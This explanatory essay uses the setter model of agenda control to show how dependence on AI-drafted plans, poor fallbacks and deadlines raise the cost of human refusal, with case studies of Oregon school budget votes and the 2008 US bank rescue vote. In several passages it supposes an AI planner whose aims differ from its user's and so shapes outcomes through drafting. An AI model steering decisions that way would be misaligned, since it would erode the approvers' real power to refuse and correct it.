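# How dependence on AI-drafted plans raises the cost of human refusal

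## Why the power to say no depends on what happens next

An AI-drafted plan is a proposed course of action that an AI system has mostly written and a person or body must approve. Governments have begun to write rules this way. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to use a version of Gemini, Google's AI model, to write federal regulations. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff in the US Congress draft bills with Claude and ChatGPT. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) describes how the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, had ChatGPT turn another county's proposed data-center rules into a local ordinance.

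People make the final decision in all of these cases, and they can say no. Economists and political scientists were asking how much that power is worth long before language models existed, mostly by studying budgets and vetoes. Their answer depends on what happens after a refusal.

The *proposer* is whoever decides which plan goes forward. The *approver* can accept or reject the plan but cannot rewrite it. The *reversion outcome* is whatever follows a rejection, such as last year's budget, the old law, or a job that nobody does. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, list many settings with this structure, including a president who receives a bill from Congress, a legislature that may not amend a treaty, and voters deciding on a proposed budget.

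### The setter model

The basic result comes from *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978). Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that a budget referendum often lacks the competition assumed by the usual theory of the time, in which two candidates competing for votes both moved towards the level of public spending that the median voter liked best. In a referendum, a school board or public agency writes one budget, voters accept or reject it, and the law fixes what happens after a rejection. Voters can't hold out for the budget they would prefer, because nobody will offer it. Romer and Rosenthal called the party with this monopoly the "setter", which gave the setter model its name.

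Their setter wants the largest budget that will pass, though not necessarily from bad motives. A school superintendent, they wrote, "may quite sincerely believe" that more of the service is good for the community.

The result is easiest to see with one approver and a line of possible plans running from 0 to 100. Say the approver likes plan v best, and any other plan x costs her (x − v)², so that a plan twice as far from her ideal is four times as bad. The reversion outcome q lies below v. The proposer's own favourite, s, lies above v. She accepts x if it is no worse for her than refusing, which means

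(x − v)² ≤ (q − v)².

So x may lie as far from her ideal as q does, on either side. She accepts anything from q up to 2v − q. The proposer knows this and picks whatever in that range suits it best:

**accepted plan = the smaller of s and 2v − q.**

Squaring the distance is a convenience here, and Cameron and McCarty get the same range with losses proportional to distance. The results below are for three different reversion outcomes, with the approver's ideal at 50 and the proposer's at 100.

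| Reversion outcome | Accepted plan | Departure from her ideal | Approver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 10 | 100 |
| 20 | 80 | 30 | 900 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2,500 |

The proposer has the same aims and skill in every row. Only the consequence of refusal differs, and it moves the outcome from a mild compromise to everything the proposer wanted. The third column measures *extraction*, which is how far the accepted plan departs from the approver's ideal towards the proposer's. In each row the approver ends up exactly as well off as if she had refused. She does better only when the proposer's aims are modest. For example, if the proposer's favourite were 70 and the reversion outcome 0, it would propose 70 and she would accept, losing 400 instead of the 2,500 she would have lost by refusing.

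Romer and Rosenthal proved the general version for a whole electorate. Their first proposition is that making the reversion outcome worse for some voters and better for none never shrinks the budget that passes. Their second covers the common case in which the same tax rules apply whether the budget passes or fails. If reversion spending is below the median voter's ideal, cutting it either raises the approved budget or leaves it unchanged. If reversion spending is at or above that ideal, no larger budget can win a majority, so the setter must accept the reversion spending.

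They illustrated this with a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge and must tear it down to build the new one. The department likes expensive bridges. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the condition of the old one, provided the project is worth doing at all. In the model, the old bridge's condition matters a great deal, because a voter with a bad bridge will accept a far more lavish replacement. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a new one that every one of them would prefer to be smaller.

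They also applied the result to zero-base budgeting, a reform Congress was then considering that would regularly require federal programmes to justify their budgets from zero. The reform was meant to cut waste, but Romer and Rosenthal suspected it could increase waste in any programme that most legislators wouldn't dare to let lapse. Rejecting the agency's proposal would leave the programme with no budget, so the agency could use that threat to get more money. A reversion budget above zero would restrain such agencies better. Romer and Rosenthal proposed testing the theory in Oregon, where a formula dating from 1916 set each school district's reversion budget.

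If the proposer knows what the approver will accept, it never offers anything she would reject, so she never refuses. Cameron and McCarty conclude that the strength of a veto can't be judged from how often it is used. In the table above, the approver said yes all three times, but she got close to what she wanted in one case and nothing in another. A high approval rate for AI-drafted plans is therefore weak evidence about how strong the approver's veto is. Kingsland's council passed its data-center ordinance unanimously, and Wilkins (2026) reports in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* that one member praised the work but admitted not knowing who had put it together. The vote count alone doesn't show whether the council was happy with the text or just preferred any standards to having none.

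### Good plans and bad fallbacks

So far a plan is only a position on a line. Real plans are also better or worse made, and people value that whatever their politics. Hirsch and Shotts (2025), in *Veto Players and Policy Development*, build this in by giving everyone a utility of quality minus squared distance. Suppose a plan is worth k to the approver before she counts any departure from her ideal, and refusal is worth r. A plan that departs by d is worth k − d² to her, and she accepts it if that is at least r. The largest departure she tolerates is

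**d = √(k − r).**

A gap of 100 between plan and refusal allows a departure of 10. A gap of 400 allows 20. (The earlier result is the special case in which the plan has no quality of its own. With a reversion outcome of 20, refusal is worth −900, the square root of 900 is 30, and she accepts up to 80.)

The gap between the plan and refusal can widen because the plan improves or because refusal gets worse. The formula gives the same departure either way, but the approver should distinguish the two. Suppose the plan is worth 100 to her and refusal is worth 0. The proposer departs by 10, which takes away 100 and leaves her at 0. If the plan improves to 400, the proposer departs by 20, which takes away 400 and again leaves her at 0. The proposer gets all of the improvement, which may seem unfair, but the approver has lost nothing. If instead the plan stays at 100 and refusal falls to −300, the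 gap is again 400 and the departure again 20, but she ends at −300. Someone who saw only the accepted plans would see the same drift towards the proposer in both cases.

In Hirsch and Shotts's model, a drafter must invest in a plan's quality up front. A sole drafter facing a decision-maker who is free to choose moves the plan away from that person's ideal by the distance between their two ideals divided by the unit cost of quality. If the ideals are 50 apart and the unit cost is 5, the drafter departs by 10 and supplies quality worth 100 to make the plan acceptable. Halving the unit cost doubles the departure to 20 and raises the quality to 400. Hirsch and Shotts write about the US Senate and make no claim about AI. But if AI systems make good plans easier to write, the model implies plans that are better made and further from what the approver wanted, though she loses nothing as long as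 her fallback holds.

A drafter can turn all of its plan's quality into concessions from the approver only under two conditions. First, the quality must be inseparable from the plan. Hirsch and Shotts stress that a decision-maker gets that quality only by adopting the drafter's actual proposal, which gives the drafter what economists call "real authority", meaning effective control without the formal right to decide. An approver who can keep the good engineering and strike out the parts she dislikes concedes nothing. Second, the drafter must have no competitor, because a rival would limit the concessions it can extract.

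AI might well help the approver on both counts. ProPublica reports that Gregory Zerzan, the Transportation Department's general counsel, told colleagues that getting a draft rule out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. A critic of the rule could get a rival draft just as fast, which is a reason to doubt that AI drafting must favour whoever drafts. But checking has not sped up at the same rate. Lawyers for Congress told Stan that repairing an AI-drafted bill takes them longer than writing one. Where that holds, an overworked approver with the right to amend a draft can in practice only accept or reject it.

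### What the model assumes

The formula assumes that the proposer and approver want different things, that the proposer makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, that it knows what the approver will accept, and that it has no control over the reversion outcome. Each assumption can fail, and the failures don't all shift the result in the same direction.

A proposer can exploit a bad reversion outcome only if its aims differ from the approver's. If both want exactly the same thing, it will propose 50 in every row of the table, whatever the reversion outcome. An AI planner that shared its user's aims would therefore extract nothing, however badly the user needed it. This is the best argument for relying on such systems, and it is a strong one. But a user with a bad fallback still loses protection against the planner's mistakes. Suppose the planner shares her aims but misjudges her ideal and proposes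 70. With a reversion outcome of 40, she refuses, because accepting would mean a loss of 400 and refusing a loss of 100. With a reversion outcome of 0, she accepts even if she has spotted the error, because refusing would now mean a loss of 2,500. She will accept a plan only if, as far as she can judge, its loss is no greater than the loss from refusing. A bad fallback therefore raises the largest loss she will accept, whether that loss comes from honest error or self-interest.

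When there is one approver, limiting the proposer to a single offer matters less than one might expect. Cameron and McCarty describe a proof by the political scientist David Primo that a proposer who can return repeatedly after a refusal makes the same offer it would have made if it had only one chance, provided everyone's preferences are known. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) studies a proposer that puts a series of plans to a group of voters, with each accepted plan becoming the default for the next vote. Over a wide range of issues, this proposer gets its favourite outcome wherever the series began, even though the voters understand what is happening. Different majorities can approve different steps. A decent fallback that protects a single approver may therefore not protect a committee that has to vote repeatedly.

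If the proposer doesn't know what the approver will accept, refusals reappear. Cameron and McCarty work through a case that fits the scale used here. The reversion outcome is 0, the proposer wants 100, and the approver's ideal is either 25 or 60. Either kind of approver will accept 50, but only the one at 60 will accept 100. The proposer tries 100 if it thinks the chance of facing the approver at 25 is below one half, and it is refused if that is the approver it faces. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) describes the same choice for a proposer facing a committee. Uncertainty therefore gives the approver some protection. An approver at 60 benefits from being mistaken for one at 25, since she then gets 50 instead of 100, and she may refuse a tolerable plan now to earn that reputation. A proposer with a long record of her past decisions would be harder to fool.

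Often the approver isn't sure of her own ideal either, and the plan comes with an argument for it. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) models this by letting the proposer choose what she learns. If refusing leaves the outcome at 0 and her loss is the square of the outcome's distance from her ideal, she accepts a plan up to twice her expected ideal. Suppose her ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from −100 to 100. Her expected ideal is then 0, so she accepts nothing above 0. Now the proposer, whose favourite outcome is 100, commissions an honest study that reveals only whether the approver's ideal is positive. Half the time it is, and her expected ideal rises to 50, which is just enough for her to accept 100. If her true ideal turns out to be 10, she would have been much better off refusing. Kim and colleagues find that persuasion adds most to the proposer's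 power when the two sides start out far apart.

Real people also refuse out of pique. In the ultimatum game, a laboratory experiment, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other declines. People regularly turn down stingy offers that they would accept if they were purely self-interested, and proposers tend to offer more than the theory predicts. Cameron and McCarty caution that this game differs from veto bargaining in several ways, notably that its reversion outcome never varies. Still, it suggests that the formula gives more an upper limit on extraction than a forecast.

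Romer and Rosenthal assumed that a statute set the reversion outcome and that the setter could not change it. This assumption needs the most scrutiny, because a proposer that could lower the reversion outcome from 40 to 0 would gain 40 points on the line without improving its plan. Romer and Rosenthal noted that an agency may well prefer a rule that keeps the reversion outcome low.

### Who the proposer is

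When an AI drafts a plan, the proposer could be the AI system that writes the text, the company that supplies the system, or the official who uses it. Their goals can differ, and evidence that one is steering outcomes is not evidence about the others.

At the Transportation Department, the official's role is the easiest to see. Google trains and supplies Gemini, which produces a draft. Agency leaders choose which rules to write and what to send to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews federal regulations. Zerzan's stated aim was volume. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes that ProPublica saw, and "We're flooding the zone." That is his agency's aim, and nothing in the reporting suggests that Gemini or Google had any particular aim. Kingsland looks similar, in that the city manager, Lee Spell, chose the model text, gave the instruction and took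 the result to the council.

The supplier's influence is harder to see. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, argues that a company that trains a commercial AI model also limits which recommendations the model can produce, and that customers can neither inspect nor renegotiate those limits. Park tested whether changed circumstances could get models to reverse their advice on 20 either-or business dilemmas, and also had models rank the interests of different stakeholders. Meta's Llama was available both before and after alignment, the training that fits a model to its maker's values, so Park could isolate the effect of alignment. After alignment, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation and ranked stakeholders' interests differently. Commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic were about as rigid or more so, though Park could only observe their rigidity from outside.

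That makes the supplier a limited kind of proposer, because it rules out some plans without picking the one that reaches a manager's desk. Nobody downstream sees the plans it rules out. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) makes the general point that whoever controls which alternatives appear can shape a decision without any right to approve it. Some of this is deliberate and welcome, since the same training keeps a model from recommending dangerous things, and Park accepts that there is a tradeoff between safety and flexibility. The experiments establish that the limits exist, but not that any supplier has used them to profit at a customer's expense.

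An AI system's influence over a proposal depends on how much of its draft the user keeps. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied a trading game in which people could ask an AI adviser for help. Of those who asked it to suggest an offer, 70.6% sent the suggestion unchanged. When accepting or rejecting other people's offers, players kept to their own first judgement 96% of the time, even against the AI's advice. Players were trading chips in a game and chose whether to use the adviser, but the pattern is suggestive. They made their own yes-or-no decisions but often let the AI draft their offers, and in the setter model power comes from drafting. If an official passes on the AI's text unchanged, the system has in practice written the proposal. The 70.6% figure doesn't show whether the system has aims that differ from the user's.

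### How refusal gets costlier

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), people who review an AI system's actions need "adequate information, competence, time, and a practical ability to refuse". In the model, this means that refusing must be a worthwhile option for them and that the proposer must believe they are willing to refuse. These conditions can fail in three ways.

Dependence gradually weakens the power to refuse. People let go of the skills, staff, tools and other suppliers that would see them through a refusal (their *fallback capacity*), or they sink money into arrangements that pay off with only one supplier, which exposes them to what economists call hold-up. Deadlines weaken that power quickly, because an alternative that takes a month to arrange is useless to someone who has to answer tonight or within seconds. A vow to refuse also has no effect if the proposer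 expects the approver to break it. For example, an approver whose fallback is 0 may vow to reject anything above 60, but she will accept 90 if offered it, and a proposer who foresees this problem of *time inconsistency* will ignore the vow. A refusal is *credible* when the approver would carry it out and the proposer expects her to.

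## Oregon school budgets: what changed when the cost of a no vote changed

Until 1991, property taxes paid for about 70% of public schooling in Oregon. School administrators wrote their district's budget, voters accepted or rejected it, and the state constitution fixed how much the district could raise if they rejected it. In 1987 the state raised that fallback amount, while administrators continued to write the budgets. The change makes Oregon an unusually direct test of the setter model.

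The fallback came from a 1916 constitutional amendment that limited each tax levy to the preceding year's total plus 6%, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure Nos. 320-321, Tax and County Indebtedness Limitations Initiative (1916)*. The amount a district could levy without a vote became known as its tax base. Each year's limit built on earlier ones, so a base could reflect what a district had needed decades before. Linhares's *Recent History of Oregon's Property Tax System* (2011) explains that districts permanently lost any growth they didn't use. A district that passed up $20,000 one year gave up $21,200 the next and $22,472 the year after.

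Voters could approve a larger tax base, but in 1989, 100 of Oregon's 303 districts still had none (Mathis, 1989, *Oregon Voters To Decide Fate of Tax-Base Plan Next Week*). Before 1987, a failed vote left a district without a tax base with no local operating levy, only state aid and some money from an intermediate education district.

After voters rejected a levy, a district could hold more votes, up to a yearly limit that was never more than eight. In May 1984, voters approved only 15 of 105 levies. Jan Ryan, a state education official, said in Education Week's *Grades Are Skewed* (1984) that residents tended to vote no the first time, which forced districts to trim their budgets before the next ballot. If the votes kept failing, schools could close, and in some districts they stayed closed for months.

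### How much the threat of closure was worth

Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 Oregon districts that held budget votes in 1971. They statistically modeled the budgets that administrators proposed and the share of voters who said yes, over up to three votes per district. They estimated the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameter values that make the observed proposals and votes most probable. The model adjusted for family income, the number of students per family and the cost to a typical household of an extra dollar of spending per student.

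They estimated that a fallback below about $211 per student was too little to keep schools open. Districts just below that threshold proposed budgets 14.3% larger than districts just above it. At 1971 spending levels, the difference was roughly $100 per student, and the average proposal was $957. Given the standard error, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 25%.

Above the threshold, the simple model predicts that a higher fallback should lead to smaller proposals, but a fallback 10% higher went with proposals about 2% larger. Romer and Rosenthal had already shown that the effect could go either way when turnout is uncertain. Another possible explanation is that voters who cared more about schools had approved larger bases. Either way, administrators' leverage in Oregon seems to have come from the prospect of closed schools, and a slightly low fallback gave them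 no visible advantage.

Much of that leverage may also have come from voters believing the fallback was worse than it was. State aid averaged $229 per student and didn't depend on the vote, but Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters overlooked about 97% of it. If voters had counted all of it, nearly every district would have been above the threshold. In the setter model, what an approver will accept depends on what she expects to happen if she refuses, so correcting her beliefs can protect her as much as improving the fallback itself.

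Ladha and colleagues inferred what voters believed from spending patterns rather than by asking them, and later evidence on state aid conflicts with their inference. In *Political Markets, Property-Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, Stevens and Mason (1996) studied Oregon districts that held votes between 1981 and 1986 and found that large districts used state aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar. That would be unlikely if voters didn't know the aid existed. But they too found that large districts used inadequate tax bases and implicit threats of closure to get more money than the median voter wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley also found that size mattered when they studied 544 New York districts in the 1975–76 school year. Large districts behaved more like budget-maximizers, while proposals in small ones were closer to what the median voter wanted.

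In 1971, voters who refused the first offer mostly didn't get a better one, although Ryan's account suggests that they could. All 111 districts eventually passed a budget: 69 on the first vote, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and 4 on the fourth. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 proposed the same budget again, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their proposal by more than 2%. The average second proposal was $973 per student, down from $985.

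When rejected budgets passed on a second or third try, Ladha and colleagues suspected that the voters had changed more than the offers had. They cite Rubinfeld's survey of a Michigan district where a budget failed and then passed unaltered, apparently because more women with school-age children voted. In some Oregon districts the number of no votes fell even as turnout rose sharply, so some people may have switched sides as school closure came nearer.

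### The safety net

During the recession of the 1980s, levies failed repeatedly in many districts and some schools had to close early. In May 1987, 55.5% of Oregon voters approved a constitutional amendment that became known as the school safety net. Section 11a of the state constitution now let a district levy as much for operations as it had the year before, even if voters rejected its levy. Previously, a district without a tax base had no local levy after a failed vote.

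Under the setter model, raising the fallback budget should sharply reduce what administrators can get. If the median voter's ideal budget is 50, raising the fallback from 0 to 45 would cut the largest budget she accepts from 100 to 55.

Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) used the policy change to test this in *The twilight of the setter*. They found that from 1987 through 1990 the safety net "sharply limited" administrators' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. Administrators still had sole control of the proposals, so this is good evidence that their earlier power had depended on what would happen if voters said no.

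But the same amendment also limited districts to one request for a new tax base each year, which gave administrators fewer chances to raise their permanent funding. Oregon had also changed its election rules abruptly earlier in the decade, so districts did not operate under the same rules throughout the years before the safety net. *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting* (2014), by the same three researchers, uses votes from 1980 to 1983, when districts could put two budget proposals to voters at once.

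Voters may also have been losing patience with taxes. Linhares reports that property taxes across Oregon rose 114% during the 1980s, while the assessed value of property rose only 53%. In November 1990 voters passed Measure 5, which capped property taxes and made the state replace the money schools lost. Voters frustrated with taxes might have rejected large budgets even without a safety net.

The safety net greatly raised the fallback budget in districts with no tax base but did much less for those whose base already covered their costs. This difference helps to separate these explanations, because a general tax revolt should have restrained budgets in both groups, while the safety net should have restrained them mainly where the fallback had been low. The 1971 estimates also support a causal reading. They compare districts within a single year, so a statewide change in mood can't explain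 them. It's reasonable to conclude that a better fallback reduced administrators' leverage, but the two studies don't establish by how much.

Linhares describes the safety net as a stopgap because it made no allowance for inflation or rising enrolment. By May 1989, 48 districts were relying on it. One was Josephine County, in southwestern Oregon, where Mathis reported that the schools had $800,000 less revenue than two years earlier. The district had laid off 65 employees and had no physical-education, music or art teachers. For a time it stopped all bus service for its 5,600 students. Voters there could now refuse a levy without closing the schools, but much of the harm fell on students.

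A fallback based on last year's budget can also preserve increases that voters accepted only under threat. Suppose the median voter wanted a levy of 50 but had accepted 80 because she feared the schools would close. Under the safety net, the district could keep levying 80 without her approval. She would be protected from a demand for 100, but she could get back to 50 only by waiting for inflation to reduce the levy's real value. An approver who wants a fair fallback should therefore try to secure it before making large concessions.

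### Proposers who don't take everything

The setter model assumes that a proposer takes everything the approver will tolerate. Eavey and Miller (1983) tested a similar claim by the economist William Niskanen in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*. Niskanen had argued that a government bureau with a monopoly over proposals could impose its favourite of the options the legislature preferred to the status quo. In Eavey and Miller's experiments, the monopoly let the proposer bargain with the voting group but not dictate the result.

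Approvers with bad fallbacks may need a safety net less urgently where proposers hold back or people are willing to punish greed. But Oregon's administrators did ask for more when the fallback was very low, so proposers' restraint is a poor substitute for a safety net.

In a brain-imaging experiment that Alan Sanfey and colleagues published in 2003, participants in the ultimatum game rejected unfair splits more often when they thought a person had proposed them than when they thought a computer had. If the same is true of AI-drafted plans, people may accept terms from an AI system that they would have rejected in anger if a human had proposed them, which would weaken an informal check on proposers. However, Sanfey's computer was nothing like a modern AI model, and an approver may well be angry at the official who puts the plan forward.

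A proposer can also reduce resistance by returning favours. Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* describes an experiment in which a committee voted on a series of proposals in an order set by the chair. Chairs chose the order to suit themselves, but the other members did little to punish them because chairs returned support more often than ordinary members did.

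Another possible remedy is a second proposer. In *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, Eavey (1987) tested competition between bureaus in experiments with three-person committees, and the results suggest that giving two bureaus the same job is not enough. Similarly, a second AI drafting tool might not help much if both tools produce similar plans or the same official chooses between them.

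### Proposers who can come back

Oregon's districts could try again after losing a vote. Repeated proposals may help a single approver when the proposer doesn't know exactly what she wants. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (2022) explains why by comparing the proposer to a monopolist selling a durable good. An approver who expects a more moderate plan later can refuse the current one, just as a buyer who expects the price to fall can wait. She judges each offer against the next one she expects, so she may do well even with a poor fallback.

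The proposer can get round this by what the same paper calls leapfrogging. The proposer starts with a modest plan that appeals only to an approver who wants a small change. An approver who wants a bigger change rejects the plan because she expects a later one closer to her ideal. Her refusal reveals that she would accept a more ambitious plan, which the proposer can then offer. This works because an approver has an ideal point and can dislike a plan for doing too little, whereas a buyer always prefers a lower price.

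Voters who hold out for better terms also have to be able to tolerate the delay. In *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, everyone prefers an early agreement, so holding out hurts the voters too. That may partly explain why Oregon's administrators conceded so little in 1971, when every failed vote brought the schools closer to running out of money.

A group of voters can do much worse than a single approver. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, which appeared in print as *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023), illustrates this with four policies, w, x, y and z. Three voters could have the following preferences.

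| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The current policy is z. In each of three rounds, the proposer offers an alternative to the current default. Whatever wins becomes the default for the next round, and the winner of the last round takes effect. In a straight majority vote, y beats z, x beats y and w beats x. The voters know all of this and look ahead.

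In the last round, the proposer offers its favourite among the policies that can beat the default. It offers w if the default is x, x if the default is y, and y if the default is z.

Suppose y is the default in the second round and the proposer offers x. Accepting x leads to w in the last round, while keeping y leads to x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they accept x.

In the first round, the default is z and the proposer offers y. Accepting y leads to w, as just described. Refusing it leaves z as the default with two rounds to go, which leads first to y and then to x. The real choice is again between w and x, so voters 1 and 3 accept y.

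The group therefore ends up with w, the proposer's favourite, even though all three voters prefer the original policy, z, to w. They would all gain from a binding agreement to keep z. Without one, each knows that if z reached the last round, voters 2 and 3 would vote for y instead.

Ali and colleagues prove that, given enough rounds, the proposer always gets its favourite policy, or comes as close to it as it likes, under a condition they call manipulability. The condition is that for every policy except the proposer's favourite, there is an alternative that both the proposer and a majority prefer. This almost always holds when a policy has three or more separate dimensions, and it also holds when the proposer can add payments or local projects to win votes.

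The result doesn't generally apply to the size of a single school budget. If the default is already what the median voter wants, no majority will agree to raise or lower it. Most AI-drafted plans are more complicated. A draft ordinance might set noise limits, water use, fees and building heights together, and different majorities could support different changes. Ali and colleagues point out that a proposer may gain by bundling a simple question with other issues, even settled ones.

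For this kind of decision, a safety net gives a committee little protection, even when the default stays fixed throughout the procedure. Separating the issues would help more. So would giving one member a veto, since the result about added payments fails if any single voter can block a plan. Having no deadline can also help. Ali and colleagues cite earlier models in which endless opportunities to reconsider severely limit the proposer's power, and they say a proposer with no natural deadline would benefit from inventing one.

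### When the fallback gets worse

Romer and Rosenthal assume that the proposer can't change the reversion outcome (what happens if the proposal fails). In Oregon this was true of the legal limit on taxes, but administrators still had some control over what a failed vote would mean in practice. They could spend the district's reserves and decide which services to cut first. Josephine County was one of eight districts that had used up their cash reserves to keep operating. Nothing in the reporting suggests that it did so to frighten voters, but a district that wanted to frighten them could have made the same choices.

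Political scientists have studied a similar behaviour, *policy sabotage*, which means deliberately making a policy work badly. In their models, the saboteur is usually someone other than the proposer. *A theory of policy sabotage* (Hirsch and Kastellec, 2022) models an opposition party that interferes with the government's policy to win the next election, and finds that this can work even when rational voters can see it happening. *Dynamic Policy Sabotage* adds that when a policy has only moderate support, the opposition puts more effort into sabotage as the election approaches.

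*Bureaucratic Resistance and Policy Inefficiency*, by Heo and Wirsching, is closer to the Oregon case because the saboteurs it describes run the service. Bureaucrats who dislike a reform can let the service deteriorate after a politician enacts it. Voters can't tell whether the reform or the bureaucrats caused the problem, so they may blame the politician. A politician who expects this may avoid the reform. Such resistance is most likely when voters are torn between the reform and the status quo.

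These models are about elections, and none of them includes a proposer who damages the fallback before making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. But a proposer in the setter model would have an obvious incentive to do so, so a safety net protects the approver only if the proposer can't damage it. It also has to guarantee something she values. Oregon guaranteed a sum of money and left administrators to decide which services it would pay for.

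When an AI system drafts plans, the official who manages the staff and the company that runs the system usually have more direct control over the fallback than the system does. An official could cut the people who used to draft plans by hand, or a company could withdraw an older product that customers had kept as a backup. Either might do so for an ordinary reason, such as saving money, but the approver would still lose bargaining power.

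A fallback can also get worse without anyone damaging it. *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (Callander and Martin, 2025) adds this to the setter model. As technology, society and the economy change, an old policy fits the world less well, and the need for "something to be done" gives the party that controls proposals an opportunity. Oregon's safety net had this weakness because it froze the levy in dollars. At 4% annual inflation, a levy frozen for five years loses about 18% of its purchasing power.

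State leaders tried to fix the problem in May 1989 with another constitutional amendment. It would have given an up-to-date tax base to the 100 districts that had none, and let it grow by up to 6% a year without a vote. Nearly 59% of voters rejected the amendment, which left those districts with the frozen levy as their fallback.

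## Two refusals under a deadline: the 2008 bank rescue vote and the 2015 Greek referendum

Oregon's frozen levies lost value over years, but in two later cases the fallback got worse within days. In September 2008, during a financial panic, the US House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion bank rescue and passed an expanded version four days later. In July 2015, with their banks shut, Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms for further loans. Their government accepted another set of terms about a week later.

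### Offers that expire

An *exploding offer* lapses before the recipient can compare alternatives. In some job markets, as Niederle and Roth (2002) note in an early draft of *Market Culture*, employers routinely expect an answer before a candidate has heard from anyone else. The candidate should accept if

**value of the offer > expected value of waiting − cost of delay.**

Suppose a supplier offers an official a plan worth 60 to her. If she waits a week, there is an even chance that a rival will offer one worth 90. With no plan, she has a fallback worth 20. Waiting reduces the value of whatever she gets by 5.

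If the first offer stays open, she can return to it when no rival appears. Waiting then gives her 90 or 60 with equal chance, an average of 75, or 70 after subtracting 5 for the delay, so she should wait. If the offer lapses tonight, waiting gives her 90 or 20, an average of 55, or 50 after the same subtraction. She should then accept the first offer, which is worth 60, even though the supplier has not improved the plan.

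The results below are for the smallest offer she would accept on the spot.

| Cost of waiting a week | Offer stays open | Offer lapses tonight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 50 |
| 25 | 40 | 30 |

The deadline lets the supplier offer 30 less when the recipient loses little by waiting, but only 10 less when she loses a lot, because she is already in a hurry. In this example, an invented deadline helps the supplier most when there is little real urgency.

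Niederle and Roth tested exploding offers, which expire quickly, in a laboratory job market where applicants' quality became clearer over time, so hiring late produced better matches. *Market Culture* (2009) reports that firms hired inefficiently early when they could make exploding offers and applicants could not back out of an acceptance. Removing either condition led to later hiring and better matches. A dozen real markets showed a similar pattern, but Niederle and Roth treat that evidence as only suggestive because the markets differed in many other ways. The experiment suggests that an approver would benefit from more time to decide and a right to undo an early yes.

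### The House votes no

The US panic spread through money-market funds, which many investors considered as safe as cash. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in mid-September 2008, a fund that held its debt suspended withdrawals. Investors then pulled about $144.5 billion out of such funds, up from $7.1 billion the week before. These figures come from *Legislative Bulletin* (2008), a congressional briefing that mostly sets out conservatives' objections to the rescue, so there was little reason to exaggerate the emergency.

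On 19 September, the U.S. Treasury sent Congress a three-page plan, the *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008). It would have let the Treasury Secretary, Henry Paulson, buy mortgage-related assets on whatever terms he chose and hold up to $700 billion of them at any one time. It would also have barred all courts from reviewing his decisions. According to JURIST's *Senate Democrats fault lack of judicial review in Bush financial rescue proposal* (2008), the Treasury wanted Congress to consider the plan that week.

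Congress could still rewrite the plan at that stage, and by 29 September its leaders had negotiated a much longer bill with the administration. Leaders of both parties backed the bill, and ordinary members could then only vote yes or no. Members who voted no most often cited public opposition to a bailout, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House rejects historic rescue as markets take a record dive*. Some of them may have wanted the bill to pass anyway. PBS (2008) quotes Representative Paul Ryan, who supported the bill, describing his colleagues' attitude as "I want this thing to pass, but I want you to vote for it". A large body can therefore refuse a plan that most of its members would prefer to the fallback.

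As the no votes mounted, a Democratic leader walked round the chamber repeating that the market was falling. The bill failed by 205 votes to 228. The Dow Jones index closed down 777.68 points, or 7%, and ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008) puts the fall in the broader S&P 500 at 8.8%. It's hard to say how much of the fall the vote caused. ABC News' *Stocks Have Miserable Day After House Vote* (2008) reports that shares had been down all morning, but attributes those earlier losses to worry about the bill too.

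The Senate passed a revised bill on 1 October by 74 votes to 25, and the House passed it two days later by 263 to 171. Fifty-eight House members switched from no to yes, according to Don't Mess With Taxes' *Bailout vote switchers & House goodbyes* (2008).

| | Treasury draft | Rejected on 29 September | Passed on 3 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $700bn, all available at once | $250bn at once, $100bn if the president certified a need, $350bn unless Congress blocked it | Unchanged |
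| What the Treasury could buy | Mortgage-related assets | Also any other financial instrument, if needed for stability | Unchanged |
| Oversight | Reports to Congress | Also an oversight board and audits | Unchanged |
| Public stake in firms that sold assets | None required | Rights to shares, or debt | Unchanged |
| Executive pay | No limits | Limits at participating firms | Unchanged |
| Insured bank deposits | Up to $100,000 | Up to $100,000 | Up to $250,000 until the end of 2009 |
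| Unrelated measures | None | None | Energy tax credits, wider tax relief, mental-health insurance rules, money for rural schools |

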